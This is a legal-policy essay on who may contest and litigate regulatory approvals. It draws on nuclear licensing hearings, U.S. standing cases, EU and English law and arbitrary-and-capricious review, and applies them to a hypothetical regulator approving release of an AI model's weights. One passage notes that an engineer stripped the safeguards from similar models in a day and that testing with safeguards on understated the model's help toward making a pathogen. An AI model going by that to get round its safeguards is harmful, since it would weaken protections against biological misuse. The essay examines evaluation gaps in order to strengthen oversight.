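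The law firm Orrick argues in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that the process has at times produced long litigation over issues with little effect on safety or the environment. Oyster Creek partly supports this, since the groups spent more than five years on the case and the judges found nothing wrong with the final plan. But that plan differed from the one AmerGen had filed, which a count of wins and losses would not show.

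### NRC v. Texas

An outsider whom the NRC refuses to admit as a party also loses the chance to contest the licence in court. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). American power plants keep most of their spent nuclear fuel on site because the permanent store planned for Yucca Mountain in Nevada has never opened. The company Interim Storage Partners wanted to store at least 5,000 tonnes of this fuel, and possibly as much as 40,000, in Andrews County, West Texas.

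Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, asked to intervene because it was worried about contamination and endangered species, among other things. After two days of argument on several petitions, a licensing board ruled that Fasken had not met the requirements, and the commissioners agreed. The state of Texas never asked to intervene. Both Fasken and Texas commented on the NRC's draft environmental report, and the NRC responded to their comments in the final report.

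The NRC granted a 40-year licence in September 2021. Fasken challenged its exclusion in the D.C. Circuit and lost in January 2023. Texas and Fasken also challenged the licence itself in another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, which cancelled it later that year, ruling that the NRC had no power to license private storage away from a reactor.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. The Hobbs Act, which governs lawsuits over NRC licences, lets a "party aggrieved" sue within 60 days, while the APA uses the broader term "person". Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that the only parties to a licensing case are the applicant and anyone the NRC admits under section 189a. He compared Texas and Fasken to people who file friend-of-the-court briefs, who do not become parties to a lawsuit even if the judges invited their views.

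Fasken also argued that the NRC's contention rules demand more than the Atomic Energy Act does. Kavanaugh answered that Fasken could have raised this argument in the D.C. Circuit but had not. The majority also rejected an *ultra vires* claim and did not decide whether the licence was lawful.

Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that the licensing proceeding included the environmental review as well as the hearing, and that Texas and Fasken became parties by taking an active part in the review. He noted that the NRC had spent 173 pages of its environmental report summarising and answering public comments, and that it had relied on the report when it issued the licence. He also considered the licence plainly illegal, because a 1982 law authorised temporary storage only at reactors and on federal property. The majority objected that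 his definition of a party would let anyone who commented on an environmental report sue over the whole licence.

Under the ruling, the NRC largely decides who may sue over its licences. A court can still review a refusal to admit someone, but it considers only whether the person met the admission rules, not whether the licence is lawful or safe. The licence can also take effect in the meantime. Fasken's case about its exclusion ended 16 months after the NRC had approved the store. A regulator that wanted fewer lawsuits could write demanding admission rules and apply them strictly. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the NRC's present rules are stricter than the Act allows. A future petitioner could still argue that they are, although the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 1990.

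### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether to approve a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running, and it directs the agency to streamline public hearings. Congress had already pushed for faster decisions in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, but that law allowed 25 months for certain new reactors.

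The NRC first repealed a small number of procedural rules in *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025). In March 2026, it proposed much larger changes in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), aiming to finish most contested cases in 8 to 14 months. Under the proposal, hearings would start as soon as practicable after a board admitted a contention, whereas boards had generally waited for the staff to complete their review. Intervenors would have to present more of their evidence at the outset, and contentions filed after a set date would have to meet the much stricter test for reopening a closed case.

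The NRC proposed to end discretionary intervention, which let a board admit someone who lacked a sufficient interest but could help it reach a sound decision. It also wanted outsiders to file most hearing requests within 30 days of the official notice, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*.

Pillsbury (2026), a law firm with more than 60 years' experience of these cases, sympathised with the goal but warned the NRC of "unintended and potentially counterproductive outcomes". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supported clear deadlines and asked for strict standards for admitting late contentions (*NIA Public Comments*).

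The NRC announced the final version of its main rule on 30 October, and it took effect on 3 December 2026 for cases that open from that date. Most cases should finish in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), which reproduces the announcement. Gayed reports that the agency dropped its plan to demand more evidence at the start and left the standards for interest and contentions unchanged. He does not list discretionary intervention among the provisions that were saved, so the final rule probably removes it.

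Outsiders still have 60 days to request a hearing in the most complex cases, but only 45 in most renewals and 30 in the simplest cases. Once a board has admitted a contention, it has 135 days to decide a complex case and 110 for a typical renewal, except in "extraordinary circumstances". The staff no longer have to compile a file of documents for the hearing, and parties generally need not disclose internal text and voice messages.

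Starting early could hurt intervenors, who may have to argue before the staff have published the safety evaluation they want to criticise. It could also help them, because the staff can more easily look into a problem during their review.

The NRC has also changed its mandatory hearings. The Atomic Energy Act requires these for certain licences, including permits to build reactors, even if nobody objects. The commissioners question the applicant and the staff, and no opponent takes part. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) revised the procedure from 15 May. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the rule removed the specific environmental findings that the NRC used to make, and a separate policy statement streamlined the hearings and emphasised early public participation. An AI statute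 could require a similar hearing for approvals that nobody can afford to contest, but the officials holding it would have to find any flaws themselves.

### Who pays the intervenor

An intervenor needs lawyers and experts. The NRC cannot pay for them, because in 1992 Congress permanently barred it from compensating intervenors out of the funds that support its work. Groups therefore rely on donations, volunteers and low-cost legal help. The new rule at least preserves people's right to represent themselves.

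Canada's nuclear regulator has run a participant funding programme since 2011. Members of the public and Indigenous groups apply before a hearing, and a committee separate from the regulator's staff recommends who should receive money. The industry ultimately pays for the programme through fees. Recipients can commission an expert review in time for the hearing. But they have weaker rights than an American intervenor and generally cannot demand the applicant's documents.

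In California, a group that represents utility customers can recover reasonable costs after the state's Public Utilities Commission makes a decision, if the group made a "substantial contribution" to it and taking part would otherwise have caused the group significant financial hardship. The utility pays and recovers the money from its customers. A group can qualify even if the commission adopts only part of its argument. This gives groups a reason to concentrate on their best points, but they must first finance the case themselves and may get nothing back. The Oyster Creek groups might have gone unpaid under such a test, because AmerGen improved its plan without being ordered to and the board then ruled against them.

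The charity would need to hire an expert on Model M within days, so a promise of payment next year would not help much. A fund that developers financed through application fees could advance a modest sum and pay the rest if the objection proved useful. Someone other than the regulator should choose the recipients, because officials might favour the critics they find easiest to deal with.

### Intervening over Model M

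An engineered pathogen could start anywhere, so a neighbour of the developer's data centre is in no more danger from Model M than someone a thousand miles away. If the regulator required a distinctive personal risk, it might admit nobody, but if it accepted any risk at all, everyone would qualify.

A statute could instead admit people for what they know or what they would have to do in an emergency. It might cover established non-profit groups working on public health or security, and the state health departments that would respond to an outbreak. The contention rules would then screen out weak objections. Discretionary intervention was the closest equivalent in nuclear law, since boards considered whether a person would help build a sound record. But a board could allow it only when someone else had already qualified as a party, and in Model M's case perhaps no one would.

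The rival developer probably could not intervene under nuclear precedent. In the 1990s Envirocare, a radioactive-waste company in Utah, tried to intervene when the NRC allowed competitors to accept waste on what Envirocare considered easier terms than its own. The NRC refused because the Atomic Energy Act does not protect companies from competition, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Envirocare v. NRC* (1999). An AI regulator should hesitate to copy this rule, because a rival may understand the tests better than any charity. The regulator could let the rival argue about safety and leave the complaint about unequal standards to the yearly comment round.

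Suppose the statute admits the charity and gives it the 14 days between the statement of reasons and the release of the weights to file a contention. This one should succeed:

> The regulator had no adequate basis for approving the release of Model M's weights. It asked whether an untrained person could remove the safeguards and get substantial help, but tested the model with the safeguards on. The model declined 120 of the 200 questions and answered half of the other 80 correctly. If it had answered all 200 at the same rate of accuracy, it would have scored 100, close to the specialists' average of 110. In the attached statement, an engineer describes removing the safeguards from two similar models in a day, after which they declined almost nothing. The regulator should repeat the test without safeguards before the developer releases the weights.

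The contention identifies one flaw in one test that bears directly on the question the regulator set itself. It cites the published results and an expert. The regulator may have a good answer, but at this stage the charity only has to show a real dispute, which the judges would settle at the hearing.

A board would reject this one:

> Model M could help terrorists start a pandemic. The regulator's tests are superficial and its pass mark is too low. No company should release such a powerful model until governments have agreed on international rules.

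The charity does not name a test or result that it disputes, and it offers no evidence. The regulator cannot make international rules in a decision about one model. The pass mark applies to every model, so the charity should have challenged it in the yearly comment round. The charity's fears may be well founded, and arguably matter more than the scoring of one test, but judges could not resolve them by hearing witnesses about Model M.

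Petitioners must offer evidence before they can be admitted as parties, but they receive the other side's documents only after admission. Nuclear petitioners can usually find that evidence in the public application, which may run to thousands of pages. An AI regulator would have to publish a usable summary of its tests before the deadline for filing contentions, and find another way to deal with the classified parts.

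The NRC's fastest hearings take about six months, while the regulator has 30 days to examine Model M. For online access, the board could hear the case after approval, but for downloadable weights that would be too late. NRC licensing decisions normally take effect even while an appeal is pending, so an AI statute should depart from nuclear practice and hold back the weights until the board has ruled on any admitted contention. A standing board might decide this contention within weeks, because the testers could settle most of it by asking the model the same 200 questions again.

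Congress would also have to decide what happens if the regulator refuses to admit the charity as a party. If the statute allowed only a "party aggrieved" to sue, the regulator could prevent the charity from suing by rejecting its contention. Under the APA's wording, a "person" could sue without having been admitted as a party, but the charity would still have to show a court that the approval of Model M harmed it or its members.

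## Who is allowed to go to court

Before considering the biology test, an American court would ask how the approval of Model M harms the charity. Lawyers call this link between a plaintiff and a harm standing. Courts derive the requirement from Article III of the Constitution, which lets federal judges decide only "Cases" and "Controversies". Plaintiffs need standing in addition to meeting any requirements in the particular statute, such as the party status that decided *NRC v. Texas*.

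A plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete and personal, and that has already happened or is likely to happen soon. The plaintiff must also show that the decision caused the injury or probably will, and that a court order would probably prevent or repair it. A developer whose model the regulator has blocked can easily show all this, because the decision binds it directly. The charity objects that the regulator was too lenient with someone else, which makes standing much harder to prove.

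### The doctors who challenged mifepristone

The leading case on outsiders who object to a drug approval is the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), which concerned mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. When the FDA approved it in 2000, patients could take it only in the first seven weeks of pregnancy and had to visit a doctor three times. In 2016 the agency extended the limit to ten weeks, let nurse practitioners prescribe the drug and required only one visit. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for that visit, so patients could receive the pills by post. Four medical associations that oppose abortion and several doctors, none of whom prescribed the drug, sued in Texas in 2022 to undo the approval and the later changes.

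In April 2023 the trial judge in effect ordered mifepristone off the market, more than 22 years after its approval. The Fifth Circuit would have let the brand-name version stay on sale under its 2000 restrictions, but not the generic. The Supreme Court then suspended the judge's whole order during the appeals, so patients never lost access. That August the Fifth Circuit held that the plaintiffs had standing and that the 2016 and 2021 changes were probably unlawful, but it left the original approval in place.

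The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the FDA had acted lawfully. The doctors had argued that looser rules would cause more complications, which would force them to complete abortions in emergencies against their consciences. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, agreed that this would be a real injury. But federal law lets doctors refuse, and the plaintiffs could not name a doctor who had been unable to refuse since 2000.

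The doctors also said that treating these patients would take time from others and might raise the doctors' own insurance costs. They had little evidence for this, and the Court rejected the argument in principle as well. Kavanaugh wrote that if it were valid, an emergency doctor could sue over a higher speed limit, and firefighters could sue over a weaker building code.

The associations argued that they had standing because they had spent money studying mifepristone and petitioning the FDA. The Court answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". It said an earlier case, in which a landlord had given false information to a housing-advice service, was different because the lies had directly damaged the service's daily work.

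Some had suggested that if these plaintiffs could not sue, perhaps nobody could. Kavanaugh doubted this, but said that even if it were true, some disputes should be left to the political process.

The ruling excludes the arguments that a public-health charity would probably try first. The charity could not rely on any members who are hospital doctors and would have to treat the victims of an outbreak, because they are in the same position as the doctor who objects to the speed limit. It also could not rely on the money it spent on an expert to examine Model M. A charity that ran disease-surveillance laboratories might have a slightly stronger case if it could prove that the release had disrupted their work.

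### The states' suits over mailed pills

Several states have since tried to show that they can sue even though the doctors could not. Louisiana, which bans most abortions, sued in October 2025 over a 2023 rule that formally ended the in-person requirement. The trial court thought the state would probably win, but left the rule in force while the FDA reviewed it.

On 1 May 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges suspended the rule in *State of Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration*. They found that it interfered with Louisiana's power to enforce its own law, because it facilitated nearly 1,000 illegal abortions there each month. The state had also paid $92,000 for two women's emergency care in 2025 through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The judges said the doctors' case was different because Louisiana had proof of its costs.

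The FDA argued that Louisiana had no standing to sue. It did not defend the reasoning behind the rule, and had already admitted that it had not considered the matter adequately. An AI regulator could likewise concede that its test of Model M was poor but deny that anyone had the right to challenge it in court.

Two weeks later, the Supreme Court restored the rule until the appeals are over, in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026). The order was unsigned and gave no reasons, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal* (2026), and Justices Thomas and Alito dissented. A new Fifth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 9 September and seemed to doubt that Louisiana had standing, as Talking Points Memo reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical That Louisiana Can Sue FDA Over Mifepristone Being Mailed* (2026). Mckendry's *Louisiana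 presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges asked whether the state could legally blame the FDA for pills that other people had mailed.

Missouri, Idaho and Kansas are pursuing a parallel case in Missouri, and the FDA has asked the court there to pause it, according to Mealey's *3 States Say 5th Circuit Ruling In Mifepristone Case Supports Arguments* (2026). In 2024 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to let Idaho and other states join a related case because it considered their expected costs too indirect.

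A state that objected to Model M would have a weaker case than Louisiana, because it would have no medical bills to show until after an outbreak. The out-of-state prescribers were also using the 2023 rule as the FDA had expected, whereas someone who used Model M to make a pathogen would be doing what the regulator had tried to prevent. A state would have a stronger case if federal approval overrode one of its own laws, such as a ban on releasing weights before anyone had tested them without safeguards. The state could then argue that the approval had taken away its power to enforce that ban.

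### When a raised risk counts as an injury

A person can sometimes sue over a danger that has not yet caused harm. In 2004 the EPA allowed farmers and other users to keep using limited amounts of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet radiation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued on behalf of its members, but in March 2006 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because it considered the extra cancer risk too speculative, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006).

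In August 2006, the D.C. Circuit withdrew its first opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* and accepted that the NRDC had standing. The court had originally calculated the risk from the EPA's rule per year and found it trivial, but the EPA's own expert then explained that the risk made more sense over a lifetime. An industry expert put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the EPA's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. The court inferred that two to four of the NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer, which is consistent with the 2.5 to 3.9 cases those risks imply for 500,000 people. The NRDC still lost, because the international decisions it relied on were not enforceable in American courts.

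The D.C. Circuit was stricter a year later, in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). Public Citizen, which had 130,000 members, argued that a rule on tyre-pressure warning lights was too weak and would leave several hundred Americans a year with injuries that a better rule would prevent. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed that a car crash is a personal injury however many people suffer one. But nobody could say who would crash or when, and combining 130,000 remote claims did not produce a valid one. A member had to face both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial total risk after that increase. The court asked for more evidence and dismissed the case in 2008.

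The risk figures in the two decisions are hard to reconcile. If "several hundred" means 300 injuries a year among 300 million people, each person's risk is one in a million a year, or 1 in 50,000 over 20 years. That is higher than the lifetime risk that was enough in the NRDC's case. But the NRDC had better evidence, because both sides in its case relied on a model that the EPA's expert had built, while Public Citizen's estimate appeared only in its briefs.

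The Supreme Court has also become stricter. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), it refused to infer that a forestry rule would probably affect some members of the Sierra Club simply because the club had more than 700,000. An organisation must name an affected member unless the decision affects all its members. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". It also refused to count the cost of precautions against surveillance as an injury.

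### The calculation for Model M

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing Model M's weights adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a man-made epidemic over ten years. Suppose also that the epidemic would kill one million of the 340 million people in the United States, that everyone is equally exposed, and that the charity has 500,000 members. The epidemic would kill 1 person in 340, so the release raises each person's risk of death over those ten years by 1 in 340,000.

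| | Methyl bromide rule | Release of Model M's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk to one person | 1 in 129,000 to 1 in 200,000 (nonfatal skin cancer, over a lifetime) | 1 in 340,000 (death, over ten years) |
| Expected number of victims among 500,000 members | 2.5 to 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | 92 to 98% | 0.1% |

The two cases are fairly close in the first two rows, and the harm from Model M is worse. Across the country, the expected number of deaths from the release is 1,000, while the NRDC's expert predicted more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers from the pesticide. The cases differ greatly in the last row because skin cancers occur independently of one another, so a few are almost certain among half a million people. With Model M, about 1,470 members would die if the epidemic happened, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the release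 would kill none of them.

A court that looked only at each person's added risk might therefore treat the charity much like the NRDC. If the court instead asked whether the release would probably injure at least one member, the charity would clearly fail. The chance of such an injury would be only 1 per cent even if the risk were ten times higher. A test based on likely individual injury can allow a lawsuit over a few near-certain cancers but not over a small chance of a million deaths.

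The charity's best precedent is probably *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), in which the D.C. Circuit accepted an increased risk of forest fire as an injury. A fire, like an epidemic, may never happen but can harm many people at once. The plaintiffs had shown a rise in risk of about nine per cent, according to a summary in Go Syfert's *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA* (2006). If the chance of a man-made epidemic over the ten years were already 1 per cent, Model M would raise it by a tenth, to 1.1 per cent. But the people in *Mountain States* lived or worked near a particular forest, and a fire there was a familiar danger.

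The charity would also have trouble proving its figures. No regulator has an accepted model of how one AI release changes the chance of an epidemic, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred. The harm would depend on a criminal's decision, and courts are reluctant to speculate about what independent people will choose to do. The developer could also argue that blocking Model M would achieve nothing if other downloadable models offered the same help.

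### Competitors and the chip licences

Courts accept lost sales as an injury much more readily. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California rules that required carmakers to sell more electric vehicles, since drivers of those vehicles buy less fuel. The developer of a rival to Model M could similarly show that it would soon lose customers because of the release. It would also have to show that its interest was arguably among those the statute protects. That test is usually lenient, but a purely commercial complaint might fail it if the statute were only about safety.

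The sale of American AI chips to China shows that the harms people can sue over can differ greatly from the danger a decision poses. Critics of the sales mainly fear that the chips will strengthen China's armed forces. Dong argues that many businesses could challenge the licences that President Trump granted in return for a share of the revenue. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei have perhaps the simplest claim, because the licences let Nvidia back into their market. Cloud companies could lose Chinese customers who now rent computing power abroad, and American AI developers could face stronger competition from firms such as DeepSeek. American customers could wait longer or pay more for chips.

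The challengers' claims depend on the government having issued the licences because of the payments. Dong cites Trump's statements as evidence of this. A court might still doubt that cancelling the charge would stop the sales, since the government could issue the same licences for free. The challengers would also have to overcome the bar on ordinary review of export-control decisions.

States that tax Nvidia might sue too, because the company's payment to Washington reduces the profit they can tax. Suppose a state accounts for 5 per cent of Nvidia's sales and taxes that share of its profit at 8 per cent. If Nvidia paid Washington $1 billion, the state would lose $4 million in tax revenue. But if the state won, the court would cancel the charge and the chips would still go to China. None of these challengers would need to show that the chips were dangerous.

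For Model M, a court would most easily accept the rival as a plaintiff, although the charity is the one concerned about the epidemic. The rival might also settle once it had what it wanted, such as a more lenient test for its own model.

### Europe and Britain

The EU courts are even less open to outsiders. Under Article 263 TFEU, a person who challenges a decision addressed to someone else must normally show that it is of direct and individual concern to them. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines sued after the Commission refused to let Germany lower the duty on them. The Court of Justice held that a decision concerns someone individually only if special characteristics or circumstances set them apart from everyone else, in the same way as the person it was addressed to. Plaumann failed because anyone could import clementines. Under this test, people are less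 likely to be able to challenge a decision if it endangers many others too.

Even detailed knowledge of a drug may not give someone the right to challenge its approval in court. Nancy Olivieri, a Canadian blood specialist, had led trials of deferiprone, which removes excess iron from the body, and come to doubt its safety and effectiveness. She sent her concerns to the European authorities, but the Commission authorised the drug in 1999. In *Olivieri v Commission* (2003), the EU's lower court rejected her challenge as inadmissible. It treated authorisation as a procedure between the manufacturer and the authorities, and sending them evidence did not give her a right to sue. The court would probably reject the charity's challenge too, however well the charity understood Model M's test.

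Environmental groups can also use the EU regulation that implements the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. A non-profit group that is at least two years old and mainly promotes environmental protection can ask an EU institution to review its own decision. If the institution refuses, the group can challenge that refusal in court without passing the *Plaumann* test. Since 2023, individuals have also been able to request a review if at least 4,000 of them, from five or more member states, apply together.

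TestBioTech, a German group, used this procedure after the Commission authorised genetically modified soybeans. In 2018 the EU's lower court held that the Commission was wrong to treat the group's human health concerns as outside environmental law. That helps the charity only a little, because its main purpose is public health and decisions under the AI Act may not fall under environmental law. The EU could create a similar review for AI and open it to health and security groups. It would be slow, though, because an institution normally has 16 weeks to reply.

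English courts require only that a challenger have a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Greenpeace met that test in 1993 when it challenged permits for radioactive discharges from the Sellafield nuclear site, partly because 2,500 of its supporters lived in the region, though it lost on the merits. The following year, the World Development Movement, a campaign group, successfully challenged British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The court granted the group standing partly because no other responsible challenger was likely to come forward, a reason the US Supreme Court does not accept.

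English courts also limit who can bring a challenge. In 2022 the High Court held that the Good Law Project, a campaign group, was not entitled to challenge pandemic-era public appointments on the sole ground that its stated purposes covered good government in general. The Model M charity should have a stronger claim, since it has relevant expertise and a specific criticism, but it would first need a decision to challenge.

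### What a statute could change

Congress could give established health and security groups an express right to sue over AI approvals. That would settle whether the statute protects their interests, but the Constitution would still require them to show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent only 1,853 of their reports to other businesses during the relevant period. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 people could not claim damages for the false label, even if the company had broken the law in their cases, because they had suffered no concrete harm.

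A right to a particular procedure might help more. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court noted that someone living next to a proposed dam could sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would stop the dam or that the dam would be finished soon. If Congress gave health groups the right to demand that a model be tested without its safeguards, the charity would not have to prove that the regulator would otherwise have refused approval. But it would still have to show a threat to an interest as real as the neighbour's.

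A right to information would be a safer basis for suing. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue for campaign-finance records that they said the law required a lobbying group to disclose. If an AI statute required the regulator to publish its test results and the regulator didn't, the charity could probably sue to obtain them, but winning would not cancel the approval.

Article III does not apply to hearings inside an agency, so Congress could let the charity argue before a licensing board without proving this kind of injury. The charity would need standing only if it lost and wanted to appeal to a federal court. Article III does not bind state courts either, so a state that created its own approval process for AI models could let any resident challenge a decision in its courts.

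Another option is a public advocate, an official who contests approvals for people who cannot easily do so themselves. Many American states have one for electricity and gas prices, often with the power to appeal to state courts. The federal government has an Office of Advocacy for small businesses, but in lawsuits it can appear only as a friend of the court. An advocate for AI approvals would need a budget, access to the testers' files and the power to appeal. That power would need to be explicit because in *Director, OWCP v. Newport News Shipbuilding* (1995), the Supreme Court refused to let a Labor Department official appeal against the denial of full benefits to an injured worker, since Congress had not clearly given the official that power.

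Even with a clear statute, a court might decide that a dispute between the advocate and the regulator was for the President to resolve if both answered to the President. A President who could dismiss the advocate could also end the appeal. The advocate would have a better chance of being heard alongside a private plaintiff, since a case can normally go ahead if one plaintiff has standing for the order they all want. If lost sales gave the rival developer standing to seek that order, the advocate and the charity could join its suit and argue that the regulator must test Model M without its safeguards. But they would lose their way into court if the rival settled or otherwise left the case.

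## What a court examines and what it can order

Suppose the charity gets into court, perhaps by joining the rival developer's suit. The judges will decide whether the regulator obeyed the law and gave adequate reasons, not whether Model M is safe. They will normally look only at the record, meaning the evidence and arguments the regulator had when it decided. This rule could hurt the charity, which learned from the statement of reasons that the testers had left the safeguards on. By then it would be too late to add its engineer's evidence about removing them to the record. Congress could solve this by requiring the record to include anything outsiders file in the 14 days between the statement and the release of the weights.

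### What makes a decision arbitrary

The APA requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The U.S. Supreme Court gave the leading explanation of those words in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), in which outsiders complained that a safety regulator had been too lenient.

In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people who do not buckle up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected about 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 the carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave off. NHTSA decided that it could no longer count on much benefit from the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion. It dropped the requirement, and insurance companies sued.

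The Court said that a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on considerations that Congress did not want it to use;
- overlooked an important part of the problem;
- gave an explanation that the evidence contradicts; or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags alone, an option it never mentioned in its explanation. Five also thought the agency had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. Once reattached, such a belt protects its user on every later trip, so drivers who wear belts only sometimes might benefit. NHTSA had cited "substantial uncertainty". The majority answered that an agency may act on uncertain evidence, but must explain the evidence it has and should generally say why it is acting before looking for more. The other four justices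 found NHTSA's explanation of the belts adequate. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for them, argued that a change of administration is a legitimate reason to reconsider a rule (Pierce 2026).

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA rather than ordering anyone to install airbags. In 1984 the government adopted a new version of the requirement.

### Scientific predictions and questions of law

Judges are more reluctant to overrule an agency when it makes a scientific prediction. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak from a sealed store, although no permanent store existed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). It said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions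 within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

An AI regulator would quote that line. Elliott (2021) argues that it was probably just a rebuke to one lower-court judge, and that other courts have inflated it into a broad doctrine. The NRC had also explained its reasoning rather than merely asserting its expertise. It had described how water might get into the store, explained why this was unlikely to matter to the licensing of any one plant, and balanced the optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one about gas escaping before the store was sealed.

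The Court gave agencies more discretion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah without studying in detail the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts owe "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to cover in an environmental study.

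Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads the ruling narrowly, because the environmental statute dictates only how an agency must study a project and the board had no power over drilling anyway. The ordinary *State Farm* test should still apply if a gap in a study leaves an agency unable to justify its decision under the statute that governs that decision. The charity should therefore argue that the regulator failed to answer the safety question in the AI statute, rather than that a report has a gap.

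Agencies get no such deference on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves, even when the wording is unclear, overruling a 40-year-old doctrine that had required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading. Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. SCOTUSblog reports that Kavanaugh drew this distinction in *Seven County*, saying that when a statute gives an agency discretion, courts ask only whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself. Bolinder (2026) argues in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that a court must establish that the agency had legal authority before it considers the agency's reasoning.

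Courts also cannot invent procedures. In the 1970s the D.C. Circuit rejected an earlier NRC rule on nuclear waste because it thought the hearing had been inadequate, although the agency had done more than the APA required. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), saying that courts may add to the procedures Congress chose only in "extremely rare" circumstances. If the AI statute doesn't provide for an expert panel or a right to question the testers, the charity can't get either from a judge.

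The regulator might argue that *Vermont Yankee* also prevents a court from asking about tests of the model without its safeguards. In *State Farm*, the Court rejected a similar argument from carmakers about airbags because the Court was asking NHTSA for a reason and leaving the procedure to the agency. A court could likewise tell the regulator that its evidence does not support its conclusion and let the agency decide how to get better evidence.

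### Three complaints about Model M

The charity's strongest complaint would be that the regulator ignored a test. Suppose, changing the facts, that two testers removed the safeguards from a copy of Model M, found that it answered most of the questions correctly and reported this in a memo. If the statement of reasons never mentioned the memo, the regulator would have overlooked an important part of the problem, and the charity would probably win. A judge can see that the memo is missing without knowing any biology. But the charity has to know that the memo exists, and it may not if the memo is classified.

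A complaint that the test was weak would usually fail. A court would let the regulator judge whether six testers were enough and whether written questions were a good guide to laboratory skill. In *Mississippi v. EPA*, environmental groups and several states argued that a 2008 limit on ozone pollution was too lenient. The D.C. Circuit (2013) upheld the health-based limit, even though the EPA's scientific advisers had unanimously recommended a lower one.

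The regulator admitted that it had not tested the model without its safeguards but, unlike the NRC in *Baltimore Gas*, did not explain why this gap was unimportant. A court would probably find no rational connection between the evidence and the approval. The *Chenery* rule would stop the government's lawyers from supplying the missing explanation later. The charity should keep this point separate from its doubts about the number of testers, or the judges may treat the whole complaint as a disagreement between experts.

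The charity's case that the threshold is unlawful would depend on the statute's wording. If Congress had prohibited approval of any model that would give an untrained person "substantial help" in making a pathogen, the judges would interpret that phrase themselves under *Loper Bright*. They would probably reject the threshold, because the regulator refuses approval only if a model performs about as well as specialists, and a model that falls well short of them could still help a beginner a great deal. They would probably accept the threshold if the statute prohibited only risks that the regulator "considers unreasonable", because Congress would then have left the choice to the regulator.

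A law that requires a regulator to make a specific finding can help a challenger as much as one that sets a precise standard. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a stricter workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the agency had not first shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. Industry won that case, but a charity could use the same argument against an approval made without a finding Congress required. In *Mississippi*, the D.C. Circuit sent back only the separate ozone limit that protects things such as crops and forests, because the EPA had not determined how much protection the law required.

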